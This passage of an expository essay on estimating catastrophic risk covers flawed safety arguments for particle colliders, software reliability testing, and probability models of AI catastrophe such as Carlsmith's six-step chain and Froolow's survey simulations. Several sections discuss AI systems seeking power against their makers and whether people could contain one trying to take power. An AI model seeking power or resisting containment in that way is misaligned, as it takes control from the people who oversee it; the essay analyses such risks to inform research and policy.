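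Some evidence avoids this problem. If a strangelet had consumed Mars, people on Earth could still be here to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the survival of other planets and of very old stars to set an upper limit on the risk from strangelets and black holes. A collapse of empty space would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see one before it arrived. There they used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If collapses were frequent, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed earlier.

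They concluded, at a classical confidence level of 99.9%, that natural disasters of these kinds would strike a given planet at most about once in a billion years. The panel's work suggested that nature would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so they put the risk from colliders below 10⁻¹² a year.

The first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was also flawed, because it applied the argument from the Earth's formation date to planet-destroying disasters in general. Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the formation date provides no information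 about the rate. In the revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for finding loopholes, and use the formation date only for the collapse of empty space, which would destroy a region even if its planets had not formed yet.

Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. Under the panel's most cautious assumptions, the factor was only ten, which would make the bound 10⁻¹⁰ a year. The revised paper keeps the larger factor but says the result depends on it.

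The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their criticism. Ord and colleagues take this as evidence that even a safety argument closely examined by experts can have a serious flaw. It is good evidence that P(not A) was not tiny, but it is little evidence about P(X | not A), because each correction weakened a bound without giving any new reason to think that the collider was dangerous.

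### What the Large Hadron Collider would have needed

In 2008 CERN was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, which would produce more energetic collisions than any earlier machine. Ord and colleagues did not try to estimate its risk. They asked how small the two unknown probabilities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable:

1. The destruction of the Earth would be at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, the population they used. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X) must be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.
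2. P(X) is at least as large as P(X | not A) × P(not A), because the other term in the formula cannot be negative.
3. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000, which they thought generous, P(X | not A) must be below about 0.15%, or 1 in 650.

Kent had guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten deaths. The requirement is then a hundred times stricter:

| Expected deaths that society accepts | Highest P(X \| not A) if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 | Highest P(X \| not A) if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 |
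|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650,000 |

Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure below 0.15% without a substantial argument. They concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final assessment, but that more checks and supporting arguments could reduce the doubt considerably.

Defenders of the collider could reply that a disaster was improbable even before anyone wrote a safety report. A strangelet disaster, for example, depended on four conditions that the Brookhaven panel had considered unlikely. If each condition had a 10% chance of holding even when the safety argument was flawed, and the conditions were independent, P(X | not A) would be 1 in 10,000. If the chance of a flaw is also 1 in 10,000, that is low enough for the limit of 1,000 deaths but not for a limit of ten.

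However, the 10% figures are invented, and physicists who were wrong about one condition might be wrong about the others for the same reason. Rae and Alexander (2017) argue in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that expert judgement is weakest where there is little relevant data and nobody understands the causes well. An estimate of what happens if the accepted physics is wrong has both problems. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what a safety claim assumes than for calculating a precise risk.

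### Whether doubt can lower the risk or forbid everything

One objection to this method is that a flawed argument may have overstated the risk, which is true in general but makes little difference when the reported risk is very low. If the reported risk is one in a billion and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, allowing for a flaw could lower the total by at most one in a trillion but could raise it by up to 1 in 1,000. If the reported risk were 99.9999%, the same reasoning would mostly lower the estimate.

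The reply is weaker when the reported figure is an upper bound on the risk. If physicists have shown that a risk is below one in a million, and the true risk is zero unless they have made a mistake, the total may stay below one in a million even with a small doubt about their argument. The reader still has to calculate the risk from a possible mistake, but need not add it to the full one in a million.

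Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel. The collider is different because physicists had described specific ways that running it could cause a disaster. But not running it could also carry a risk, since the abandoned research might have prevented some other catastrophe. A regulator should therefore use the difference between the risks of acting and not acting.

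The method still allows confidence in some very low probabilities. People can correctly assign a chance of less than one in a million to winning a lottery, because they understand how the draw works and can check the odds against the results of many draws.

The argument for the formula could also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value. In their example the probability is then

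0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### The worst case that a confidence statement allows

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have reached a similar result from a different starting point. An assessor is often willing to give only one point on a distribution, such as 99% confidence that a reactor's shutdown system fails less than once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the highest probability of failure that such a statement allows. Let x be the doubt and y the claimed value:

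1. The assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. In the worst case, it is only just below y.
2. The remaining doubt, x, covers every value from y up to 1. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail.
3. The overall probability of failure can therefore be as high as (1 − x)y + x.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X | not A) set to 1. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 and the assessor claims that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000, the doubt can be at most 0.0009, so the assessor needs 99.91% confidence. A stronger claim hardly lowers this requirement, since an assessor who claimed that the system could never fail would still need 99.9%.

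If we are only 95% confident that the risk of a disaster is below some limit, the chance of a disaster can still be about 5%, however low the limit is. The chemical works from the first section has a 95% chance of a disaster frequency below 10 in a million a year, and its lognormal distribution gave a mean of 2.7 in a million. But if a regulator knew only the 95% figure, the probability of a disaster next year could be as high as about 5%.

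For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the assessor would need more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express that much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

### When this worst case is too harsh

A system that falls short of a claim is seldom certain to fail. If q is the failure probability when the claim is wrong, and L is the limit, the largest acceptable doubt is

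x = (L − y) / (q − y).

Suppose the assessor always claims a value ten times lower than the limit:

| Failure probability if the claim is wrong (q) | Confidence needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Confidence needed for a limit of 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.91% | 99.99991% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.1% | 99.9991% |
| 1 in 100 | 90.9% | 99.991% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 99.91% |

If the assessor can show that a claim of 1 in 10,000 is wrong by at most a factor of 100, about 91% confidence is enough to meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such a cap but warn that it is harder to defend. It may be reasonable for a pump if engineers understand how it wears. It is much harder to justify for an argument that could fail because the theory is wrong, since nobody can say how far off the estimate would then be.

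Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three were very sceptical. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 1 in 100, and the mean of their judgements was about 1 in 100. The worst-case formula would have given 11 in 100, which is far more pessimistic than these experts were. But their mean was no lower than the limit they were 90% confident in, so they could not treat that limit as a cautious estimate.

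Successful use rules out the worst case, a system that is certain to fail. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an assessor who is 99% confident that a system's failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1 in 95. After only 50 successful uses in realistic conditions, it is at most about 1 in 1,750. Many more successes could lower this limit to 1 in 2,000 but no further, because the assessor has given no information about values below that.

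Bishop and colleagues calculate that if an assessor is initially 90% confident that a simple program contains no faults, enough successful use would support a claim ten times stronger than the original. However, for a disaster that can happen only once, nobody can collect a record of successful use before the first use.

Sometimes a different design makes the extra confidence unnecessary. In the early 1990s, the builders of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a computer system that would fail to shut down the reactor no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a separate and simpler shutdown system could provide more of the protection. Later tests supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

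### How many tests a low limit requires

If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. To reject a failure probability of p or higher at a 95% classical confidence level, the tester needs this chance to be at most 5%. That happens when np is about 3, so the number of failure-free tests is about 3/p. (For p = 5%, the exact formula gives the 59 runs of the 95/95 rule.)

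| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5,700 years |

Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4.6/p tests without a failure, and a single failure raises the number needed for 95% confidence to about 4.7/p. The tests also have to represent real use, and the tester has to recognise every failure.

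Some reliability requirements for aircraft software are far stricter than tests can establish. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average. Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't help enough. Using the records of six programs, Butler and Finelli projected that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find the last fault that had to be removed to meet the requirement.

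A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours can be reasonable. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show that a particular system meets the limit. They calculate that if someone starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. That person would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of running safely for another billion.

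Other evidence has to supply the remaining confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini find that it usually adds less than people hope. Suppose a company has used the same design method n times and every product has met its requirement. If we started with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next product will also meet its requirement is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. The same formula applies to safety arguments. Ord and colleagues allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider was flawed. Supporting that figure with a track record alone would take about 10,000 similar arguments, none with a serious flaw.

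A formal calculation can be useful even when it fails to support the original claim. According to Strigini (2025), it often shows that a similar but more modest claim could be proved, and what evidence people would need to collect to prove it.

### How independent arguments reduce doubt

A second argument can add confidence that further refining the first cannot, but like a second barrier in a reactor, it helps much less if the same cause can make both fail.

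Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for using several arguments in this way. People feared that the collider might make tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, the collider's black holes would have to lose their electric charge quickly to be dangerous when those made by cosmic rays are not, and stable black holes probably could not do that. If they were both stable and uncharged, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or black holes like them would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

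Suppose each of these three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments fail is one in a million. A limit of 1,000 expected deaths would then allow P(X | not A) to be as high as 15%, where "not A" now means that all three have failed. Three rather weak arguments would therefore meet the limit much more easily than a single argument with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, which required P(X | not A) to be below 0.15%.

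Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three arguments rely on the same false assumption. The chance that they all fail rises to about 1 in 10,000, and P(X | not A) must again be below 0.15%. A fourth argument with the same assumption would not help. In the black-hole analysis, the first two arguments both depend on current understanding of how black holes behave, so the evidence from stars probably adds more than a third theoretical argument would.

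Software engineers have tested whether separate teams make independent mistakes. They wanted to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote, so that one faulty version could not cause a failure. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. The chance that two fail together in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if their failures are independent, but could be as high as about 1 in 100 if they are not.

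In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written by teams that never communicate tend to fail on the same ones. For example, suppose each version has a 10% chance of failing on the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. Any two versions fail together on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

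Tests may not reveal this dependence. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of tests would probably show no joint failures, and a tester who then assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of about 300.

A regulator who can pay for only one more check should choose the one that shares the fewest assumptions with the original argument. A second team that repeats the calculation can find arithmetic mistakes but will inherit any error in the model. A team that builds its own model from the same theory can correct the model but not the theory, so it would have repeated Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth. Ord and colleagues suggest testing the theory by using it to predict smaller, more common accidents, where these exist, and comparing the predictions with the record.

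## How uncertain inputs change estimates of AI catastrophe

Estimates of the risk from particle colliders start from well-tested physics. There is no comparable theory of how likely advanced AI is to kill or permanently disempower humanity, and there are no past cases to count. People therefore usually estimate the risk by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps, judging the probability of each step and multiplying those probabilities. Their judgements of a single step can differ enormously, and the result depends heavily on how they account for those differences in the calculation.

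### Carlsmith's six steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known calculation of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. He then estimated the probability that such systems would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects, by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

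| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power against their makers' wishes but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
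| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

Because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps are closely linked. If step 3 makes step 4 more likely, the figure for step 4 should already reflect that. But a single figure for each step doesn't show how unsure Carlsmith was about that figure.

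### Froolow's simulations

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. It put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at 15% if somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities. It would have counted a figure below 3% as a major change. A health economist writing as Froolow entered an analysis that put the risk at 1.6%.

Froolow surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that took the invention of AI for granted and left out catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose. A computer then simulated the chain:

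1. It picked one respondent's answer for the first step at random, then made a separate random pick for each later step.
2. It multiplied the chosen answers to get one possible value of the overall risk.
3. It did this 5,000 times.

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had devised the method in 2018 to study why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations.

About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about one in 20 was 50% or higher. To summarise them, Froolow used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). To find the geometric mean of n odds, multiply them together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. Froolow's essay and replies to readers contain several other summaries of the same survey, which are easy to confuse:

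| How the answers are combined | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply the steps | 18.7% |
| Simple average for each step, then multiply the steps | 9.74% |
| Simple average of the 5,000 simulated risks | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated risks | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the simple average | 17.3% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

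Froolow said that accounting for uncertainty lowered the estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

### Why spread alone does not lower the mean

If the uncertain probabilities p₁ to p₆ are independent, then

E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[p₆],

where E stands for the average. This holds however widely the values are spread, and it explains why 9.74% and 9.65% are almost equal. (Random sampling and a few missing answers account for the small difference.) The fall from 18.7% to 9.74% came from changing how the answers to each step were averaged, and the fall from 9.65% to 1.6% from changing how the final results were averaged. Spread makes these averages differ, but someone still has to choose between them.

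A simpler chain makes this easier to see. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%, independently of the others:

| Steps at 90% | How likely this is | Overall risk | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 6 in 64 | 5.9% | 35% |
| 4 | 15 in 64 | 0.66% | 10% |
| 3 | 20 in 64 | 0.07% | 1.5% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 in 64 | 0.008% or less | 0.1% |

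The median risk is 0.07%. The mean is 1.6%, the same as if every step were known to have a probability of 50%.

Froolow argued that high and low estimates do not cancel out when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. Once one step has a probability of 10%, even a later step at 100% cannot raise the total. This explains well why the typical simulated risk is low. The mean is higher because of the few combinations in which nearly every step has a high probability. In the example, about 11% of the combinations account for 89% of the mean.

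A reader used Froolow's results to show that 1.6% could not be the overall probability of catastrophe. In 7.6% of the simulated worlds, the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

The method suits the question about aliens better because that calculation produces a number of civilisations, whereas Froolow's produces a probability. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined God tossing a coin and creating 10 billion civilisations for heads and none for tails. The average is 5 billion, but the chance of there being none is one half. The average is a bad guide to that chance, just as the expected number of failures was a bad guide to the chance of at least one in the earlier example of a device used 1,000 times. But if the coin decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe is the average of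 the two, 18%.

### Ways of pooling forecasts

The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for combining the opinions of several forecasters. Suppose one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 25%. The simple average is 12.6%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8%. The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean as the default, partly because it beat the simple average in two large comparisons of real forecasts. It also gives the same result whether forecasters who all see the same new evidence revise their forecasts before or after pooling them.

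The geometric mean is very sensitive to forecasts near zero. If the more optimistic forecaster says 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the simple average hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.8% to 0.18%. This sensitivity is reasonable if the forecaster has a good reason for the extra confidence, but it is a serious weakness if they typed a very small number to mean "hardly any chance". When Froolow dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

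Sevilla recommends the simple average for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another, as those of the simulated worlds do. A Future Fund employee, commenting in a personal capacity, illustrated why with a bet on two coins. One is fair, and the other is equally likely to land heads 2% or 98% of the time. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%, so you gain $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to refuse this good bet.

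The same commenter suggested combining the two methods by pooling the forecasters' opinions about each input geometrically, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the model, and taking the simple average at the end. This fits the general argument for the mean, but the pooled inputs still depend on who took part in the survey.

Froolow still weakly preferred the geometric mean but did not base the argument on it. Froolow wrote that merely finding a new way of averaging would be "mathematical sophistry", and that the important finding was the shape of the distribution.

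### Whether optimists are optimistic about every step

The simulations could combine one person's answer to step 3 with someone else's answer to step 5. A reader objected that this separates answers that belong to one consistent view of the world. Suppose Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Multiplying the steps gives a risk of one in a million for Aida's estimates and 94% for Bjorn's. If they are equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. But if a simulation picks one of their answers at random for each step, the average for each step is 54.5% and the mean risk is 2.6%.

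For two steps, the general formula is

E[p₁ × p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two probabilities tend to be high together. In the earlier six-step example, if all the steps are at 90% together or at 10% together, the mean risk is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or 26.6%, compared with 1.6% when they vary independently.

This problem remains even though Carlsmith uses conditional probabilities. These account for links between the events, but the covariance comes from links between errors in the probabilities. For example, researchers who discover that they were too optimistic about building safe systems will probably conclude that they were also too optimistic about stopping unsafe ones.

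Froolow replied that the answers in the survey were only modestly correlated, mostly with the question about how hard alignment is (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Merging closely related steps into four had little effect on the geometric mean. But the simple average rose from 9.65% to 17.3% in a comparison, suggested by another reader, of the simulations with each respondent's own chain. Froolow accepted that drawing the steps independently might be roughly halving the result, but thought this tolerable when the uncertainty covered a factor of ten. This was a large concession for the Future Fund's purposes, because 17.3% is slightly above the estimate that the analysis was meant to overturn.

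### More than one route to catastrophe

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe happens only if six things go wrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, objected that catastrophe is the default and that several things must go right to prevent it.

The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe requires a series of failures or survival requires a series of safeguards. Suppose humanity survives only if six safeguards all work, and each is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of working. The arithmetic from the six-step example then gives a 1.6% chance of survival and a 98.4% chance of catastrophe. Respondents who chose figures near 50% because they were unsure would therefore make catastrophe look unlikely in the first kind of model and almost certain in the second.

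Other readers doubted that every step in Carlsmith's chain was necessary. Even without strong incentives, some people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity. Even if safe systems were easy to build, someone might try a different design to see what happened. The chain leaves out these routes to harm because it treats a "no" at either step as ruling out catastrophe. Sampling the answers 5,000 times cannot reduce this model uncertainty, since every sample omits the same routes.

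Froolow agreed that the model's structure needed separate study, but pointed out that people who believed there were many routes to catastrophe had not published a model with probabilities that anyone could check. That is a fair criticism of the field in 2022, but a weak reason to rely on the only model available. Someone who gives 80% weight to the six-step chain and 20% to the six-safeguard version should put the risk at about 21%, with nearly all of it coming from the six-safeguard version, even though they think that model is less likely.

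### Uncertain dates

In 2023 Froolow revisited the question of structure with a model in which AI catastrophe can happen only if it comes before both a solution to alignment and any unrelated catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Carlsmith's chain has no dates, so it cannot represent the order of these events.

The survey's median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment solved a few years after a catastrophe. But about a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved first. When Froolow drew dates from the individual answers, the estimated probability of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

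Uncertainty about when alignment will be solved can lower the mean estimate of risk, because the risk depends on whether the solution arrives before the catastrophe would. Suppose a catastrophe would happen in 2055 if nobody had solved alignment by then, and the solution is equally likely to arrive in 2050 or 2070. Using the average date, 2060, would give a risk of 100%, but the actual risk is 50%. Uncertainty can also raise the estimate. If the solution were equally likely to arrive in 2040 or 2060, using the average date, 2050, would give a risk of zero, when the actual risk is again 50%.

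Part of the reduction in Froolow's estimate comes from simulations in which another disaster happened first, so that part is not reassuring. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all the risk, which Froolow acknowledged was probably unrealistic. Changing the model's structure had reduced the estimate by about a third, and Froolow expected that experts who examined other assumptions could find effects twice as large.

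### When the spread should change a decision

Froolow's most useful argument is that learning more about a risk could show people what to do about it. Suppose a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the risk is 50% if a particular bad electrician wired the house and about 1% if he did not. The owner should now find out who did the wiring, and then either replace the wiring or stop worrying.

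The same reasoning applies to AI if research can distinguish a high-risk world from a low-risk one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, so the mean risk is 5.9%. Suppose also that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units and that a precaution that costs 10 units would eliminate the risk.

1. Without further information, the expected loss is 5.9 units, so the precaution is not worth its cost.
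2. If research reveals which world we are in, we can pay for the precaution only in the high-risk world. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 units.
3. The research is therefore worth up to 4 units.

If everyone knew that the risk was exactly 5.9%, the same research would be worth nothing.

A spread of survey answers doesn't show that anyone can find out whether the risk is high or low. The Future Fund employee noted that an overall risk of 10% is consistent with an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, and also with a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The more useful description depends on what research could reveal and what the proposed precaution could change. Some experts may give a high probability because they think alignment is impossible in principle, in which case work on it is wasted. Others may give the same figure because they expect careless companies to build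 the systems, and better oversight could change that.

Froolow found that the most useful disagreement among respondents was about containment, meaning whether people could stop an AI system that was already trying to take power. Non-experts put the chance of failure at roughly one in two, while self-described experts put it at about three in four. Answers about containment were also among those that best separated high-risk simulations from low-risk ones, so Froolow recommended more research on it. That research has to produce results before anyone builds a system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

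### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

All these calculations assume that the probabilities people give are informative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together people concerned about AI and sceptics to discuss each other's reasons and find out why their estimates differ so much. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

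Most of that gap remained after the discussions, but some of its causes became clear. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups therefore disagreed partly about what counts as good evidence, and new facts about AI may not settle that disagreement.

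In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. People forecasting human extinction by AI have no past cases to count, as insurers do with accidents, and no tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids. A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. It would take about 300 comparable questions to tell a forecaster who is right to say 1% from one who should have said 0.01%, and there are no comparable extinctions to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

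That advice works for some policies. A measure that would halve the risk is worth up to 0.05% of the loss from a catastrophe on the sceptics' estimate, and up to 12.5% on the concerned group's. A government can adopt the measure if it costs less than the lower figure and reject it if it costs more than the higher one, without deciding who is right. But many disputed measures, such as long delays to new systems, may cost something in between. Baron's objection to rules that avoid probabilities applies to these. A government that refuses to estimate the risk will still approve or reject them, and so will act as if the risk were above or below the level at which they become worthwhile.

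Because the estimates are unreliable, small differences between them deserve less trust than large ones. It would be foolish to approve a system because its estimated risk was 2.9% rather than 3.1%, but that doesn't mean estimates of 25% and 0.1% should lead to the same policy.

### Reporting evidence and ignorance separately

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability hides how much the expert does not know. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Lohn gives three answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

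- **Belief**, the evidence for a star, is one in six.
- **Plausibility**, which is what remains after removing the evidence against a star, is four in six.
- **Probability**, if you take the sides you have seen as typical, is one in three.

An expert on AI could likewise divide their assessment into evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Belief is then C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N). Very different states of knowledge can lie behind the same probability:

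| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.05% | 99.85% |
| 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 50% |

The last two rows show how the concerned group and the sceptics could have had equally strong evidence for catastrophe and differed only in their evidence against it and in how much they did not know. Nobody asked them questions that would reveal whether they did.

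The second row also shows a weakness in the method. The expert has only 0.4% of the relevant evidence, and the formula assumes that the missing 99.6% would divide in the same proportion. If the expert instead assumed that the missing evidence would divide evenly, the probability would be almost 50%, and ignorance about that evidence is no reason to prefer either assumption.

The estimate also depends on how experts' assessments are combined. Suppose two independent experts assign beliefs of 0.15 and 0.20 to a catastrophe. If the rest of each assessment is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32 and the plausibility is 1. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the commonly used Dempster's rule gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule instead treats conflict between the experts as further ignorance, and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Lohn accepts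 that the available rules can produce strange results, and that experts may be no better at judging belief than at judging probability.

Separating evidence from ignorance clarifies the problem of enforcing a limit but does not solve it. If the limit were 1%, the second-row expert's belief would fall within it, but their plausibility would exceed it. A rule based on belief would allow any activity that nobody had studied, while a rule based on plausibility would forbid it. Lohn makes a more modest, practical proposal, which is to keep asking experts for a probability and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers would at least show whether more research might change the estimate.

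### Harms that nobody has imagined

Experts cannot give evidence for or against a catastrophe they have not imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides harmful events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. The paper proposes moving events out of the last group by writing detailed stories about how AI could cause a disaster.

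They take their model from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, a government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, giving the street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. No such attack had ever happened. For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated process:

1. One team writes a specific scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreading it on the New York subway.
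2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
3. An agency adds these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publishes the result, and asks for another scenario.

The benefit in their model is easy to calculate. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined disaster, ξ its average loss, and π the chance that an analyst who does not speculate systematically will think of it anyway. On average, that analyst understates the yearly loss by

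(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause $2 trillion in losses, an analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it will underestimate expected losses by an average of $1.5 billion a year. The analyst will also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year.

This result depends on the underwriters being right on average, because Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses but not for consistent exaggeration. If vivid stories led the underwriters to put the frequency at 1 in 100, they would overstate the loss in the example by $18 billion a year, 12 times the error from ignoring the scenario. The Atlanta exercise provides little evidence against such exaggeration, because insurers were asked for the size of the loss and not its frequency. Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to restrain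 exaggerated fears too, since underwriters can examine each event that a story requires.

An analyst who adds up only the detailed scenarios that have been written will miss most of the risk, because an attack on one street corner at one time of day is far less likely than a similar attack somewhere. An analyst who scales each scenario up to cover similar events may count the same disaster twice. The process also provides no estimate for events that nobody has imagined, and there will always be some. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and give too little weight to what they have still missed. Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" accidents would include those events in the total, but someone would still have to choose the category's probability.

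## Margins and confidence in the rules for frontier AI

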